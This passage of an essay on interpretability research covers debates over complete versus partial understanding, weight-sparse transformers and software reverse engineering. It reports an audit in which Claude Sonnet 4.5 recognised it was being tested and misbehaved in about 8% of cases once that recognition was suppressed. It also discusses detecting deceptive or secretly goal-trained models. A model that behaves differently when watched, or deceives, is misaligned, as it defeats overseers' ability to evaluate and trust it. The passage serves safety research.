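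Christopher Potts considers this kind of criticism unfair. Stanford's *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* gives his list of improvements that came from interpretability, including a better image classifier in 2013 and new architectures inspired by induction heads. These are good answers to the charge that the field has achieved nothing, but they all came from partial understanding, so they don't show that complete understanding is possible.

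Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defends the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), where he speaks only for himself. He compares today's methods to debugging a program by having it print messages as it runs. Each message gives a little information and may be misleading. A debugger shows the program's internal state directly, and often reveals at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. He also argues that future AI systems will probably differ a lot from current ones. If we know why a safety method works, it is more likely to keep working, or we may at least notice before it fails.

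Gao thinks the field has made good progress. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to describe how a model completes sentences like the one about Anna, Ben and the mango, and they didn't try to explain the MLP layers. Gao says his team can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models specially trained to be readable. He adds that every existing method still scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker ones for now. He concedes that full understanding may be impossible.

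A commenter on Gao's essay doubts that one can answer even a single question about a model without going through its full detail, because being certain of the answer would require showing that nothing hidden elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. If a good but uncertain argument is enough, the commenter doesn't see why anyone should call the approach ambitious.

A second commenter, a mathematician, asks whether each small region of inputs might have its own explanation, with no single explanation covering them all. The worry is reasonable because the region-by-region check that ARC used on the smallest AlgZoo network soon becomes impossible for larger networks.

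### Settling for partial understanding

Neel Nanda, who led the work on the network that adds on a circle, no longer aims for complete reverse engineering. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), he and his team at Google DeepMind say that progress towards it has disappointed them. They mention the persistent error of sparse autoencoders and *self-repair*, in which other parts of a model compensate when researchers switch one part off. Researchers who see no change in the output may then wrongly conclude that the part did nothing. Models also increasingly work through long chains of text and use outside tools, which makes their overall procedure more complicated. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, reports that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of the project "probably dead".

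The DeepMind team thinks that networks have some readable structure, which explains the main reasons for their behaviour, and a long tail of increasingly messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. Interpretability has succeeded mostly with the readable part. The team is willing to ignore the rest or to find a limit on how much the rest can affect behaviour. Such a limit would be very valuable for safety, but Gross and colleagues' difficulties with tiny transformers suggest that it may be almost as hard to find as a full explanation.

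The DeepMind team's main example of useful partial understanding is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests found no misbehaviour, but the model often recognised that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction associated with this recognition. When they subtracted that direction from the activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. They didn't need to know how the model decides what to do. The direction may also have contained ideas related to misbehaviour, in which case subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, but the team considers this unlikely. The audit could show that the original test result was misleading, but not that the model had no other way of misbehaving.

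The team wants to judge research by whether it helps with practical tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have secretly trained into a model. A later reply, *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, objects that this favours whatever improves the score, whether or not anyone understands the model better. Methods that look inside a model take extra work and have to compete with simpler methods that don't look inside. The reply argues that researchers should decide whether their goal is to do better on practical tasks or to understand the model. A commenter on the DeepMind announcement similarly complained that nobody could have planned the most important scientific discoveries around their later uses.

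The two camps are closer than their titles suggest. The DeepMind team calls complete reverse engineering "one bet among several" and doesn't want everyone to stop working on it. Gao wants measurable progress and doesn't object to practical work. They disagree mainly about where additional researchers would do the most good, and their answers depend partly on how soon they expect dangerous AI systems.

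Without a complete account, researchers can still combine several imperfect methods, as *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* recommends. Suppose one method reads a model's written reasoning, another examines its activations, and each misses 20% of deceptive answers. Together they will miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they fail on the same answers. So interpretability can be worth adding even if it is no better than the other method, as long as it makes different mistakes. Even then, the essay says, high reliability may be unattainable.

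### Training networks that are easier to read

Researchers can also avoid some of the difficulty by training a different kind of network. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

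To see whether this helped, the researchers made up 20 simple tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. For each task, they removed as much of the network as possible while keeping its error below a fixed level. They held each removed part at its average value, so it no longer responded to the input. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code about equally well. When they removed only the circuit, performance on the task fell sharply.

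They then spent about a day on each of three circuits, trying to understand them completely.

| Task | Main parts of the circuit | Their connections to the whole network |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string with the right kind of quotation mark | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a list with one bracket or two | 6 channels | 283 |
| Remember whether a variable holds a set or a string | 7 attention channels | 100 |

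In the first circuit, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark and the other records whether it is single or double. An attention head finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The researchers think someone could find this circuit without knowing what to look for, but they expect the other two to be difficult to find this way. The bracket circuit also has 59 smaller parts, with another 1,217 connections, that are not in the table. Enumerative safety depends on people finding circuits without a particular task in mind, because nobody knows every kind of harmful behaviour in advance.

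Understanding the bracket circuit can help predict when the model will make mistakes. The circuit estimates how deeply a list is nested from the average number of opening brackets per token. As an invented example, suppose the model writes two closing brackets when opening brackets make up more than 15% of the tokens so far, and one otherwise. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens gives 20%, and a simple list with 1 in 10 gives 10%, so the model closes both lists correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, the share falls to 10% and the model writes only one closing bracket. If a comment before the simple list contains an extra opening bracket, the share rises to about 20% and the model writes two.

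Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of mistake from the circuit, and the full network made them. Ordinary dense models of similar ability also failed on the long lists. Explaining one behaviour therefore helped the researchers find failures that the original test examples didn't contain, which supports Gao's position.

These sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model sparser at a fixed size makes it worse at predicting code. Increasing its total size while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both ability and readability, but then most of the computation is multiplication by zero. The researchers conclude that nobody will be able to build the most capable models this way.

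Sparse networks are also not obviously simpler in the sense of having a shorter description. If computation is proportional to the total number of weights, a sparse network has 100 to 1,000 times as many weights as a dense one. If one in 1,000 of them is nonzero, the number of nonzero weights is between a tenth of the dense network's total and about the same as that total. But each nonzero weight takes about 11 bits to locate, in addition to the bits for its value. With 16-bit values, that is about 27 bits per nonzero weight, compared with 16 bits per weight in the dense network. By this very rough calculation, the sparse network's description could be from one sixth as long as the dense one's to 1.7 times as long. The main benefit of sparsity is that people can study the network's parts separately.

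To study dense models, Gao and colleagues trained sparse ones alongside them, with "bridges" that translate between the two networks' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and translated this change into the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. These results suggest that the dense network has similar signals, but its circuits could still be much messier than those of its sparse partner.

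*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) goes further and looks for explanations of single weights. It reports that many of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zeros as explained, since a zero weight means there is no connection. That is reasonable, but it guarantees a high score if 999 weights in 1,000 are zero. The share of nonzero weights explained is a more informative measure of how complete the account is.

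Gao and colleagues suggest two ways to use their method without building a huge sparse model. They could train a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3 and look for mechanisms that recur in larger ones, or they could connect a sparse model to an advanced dense model only for a narrow subject such as deception. The second option would take less computation, but it would explain the dense model only on the inputs the researchers thought to include. Gao and colleagues also admit that capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

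### What software analysts leave unread

Analysts of ordinary software rarely try to recover a whole program. Nanda's *Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* records a conversation with Itay Yona, an expert in software reverse engineering. Program files can be hundreds of megabytes, and Yona considers working through everything a massive waste of time. Analysts start with a question, run the program on different inputs, guess how it works, and read only the code that could show whether they're right. Beginners often get lost in details, while experts think about what the programmer was probably trying to do.

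For example, an analyst can look for the part of Photoshop that checks the serial number without understanding the rest of the program. Photoshop has to call a standard Windows function to display the error message for a wrong number, so the analyst sets a debugger to stop at every such call and enters a wrong number. When the program stops, the debugger lists the functions that led to the call, and the check should be among them.

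Interpretability researchers can work in much the same way when they have seen a model do something strange. They can trace that behaviour backwards and ignore most of the network, as researchers did in the Sonnet 4.5 audit. Nanda also suggests training a small network to perform the behaviour, working out how it does so, and looking for the same pattern in a large model. Finding the pattern would be evidence, though not proof, of how the large model produces the behaviour.

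However, networks give analysts fewer clues than ordinary software does. Photoshop stores images in standard ways, and a long series of multiplications in its image-handling code probably means it is decompressing an image. With a network, analysts spend much of their effort finding out how it represents anything. There is also no programmer whose intentions they could guess.

This method isn't enough to guarantee unseen behaviour, even in ordinary software. An analyst can show that Photoshop checks serial numbers by finding one check, but showing that it has no back door means ruling one out everywhere in the code. Sometimes this full search is unnecessary because every harmful action has to go through the same few places. If a program can reach the internet only through a few operating system functions, blocking them stops it from sending data out, whatever the rest of the code does. People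 can restrict a coding model's access to files and networks in the same way without understanding its weights. But these restrictions don't stop a model from lying, because its true and false answers reach the user by the same route.
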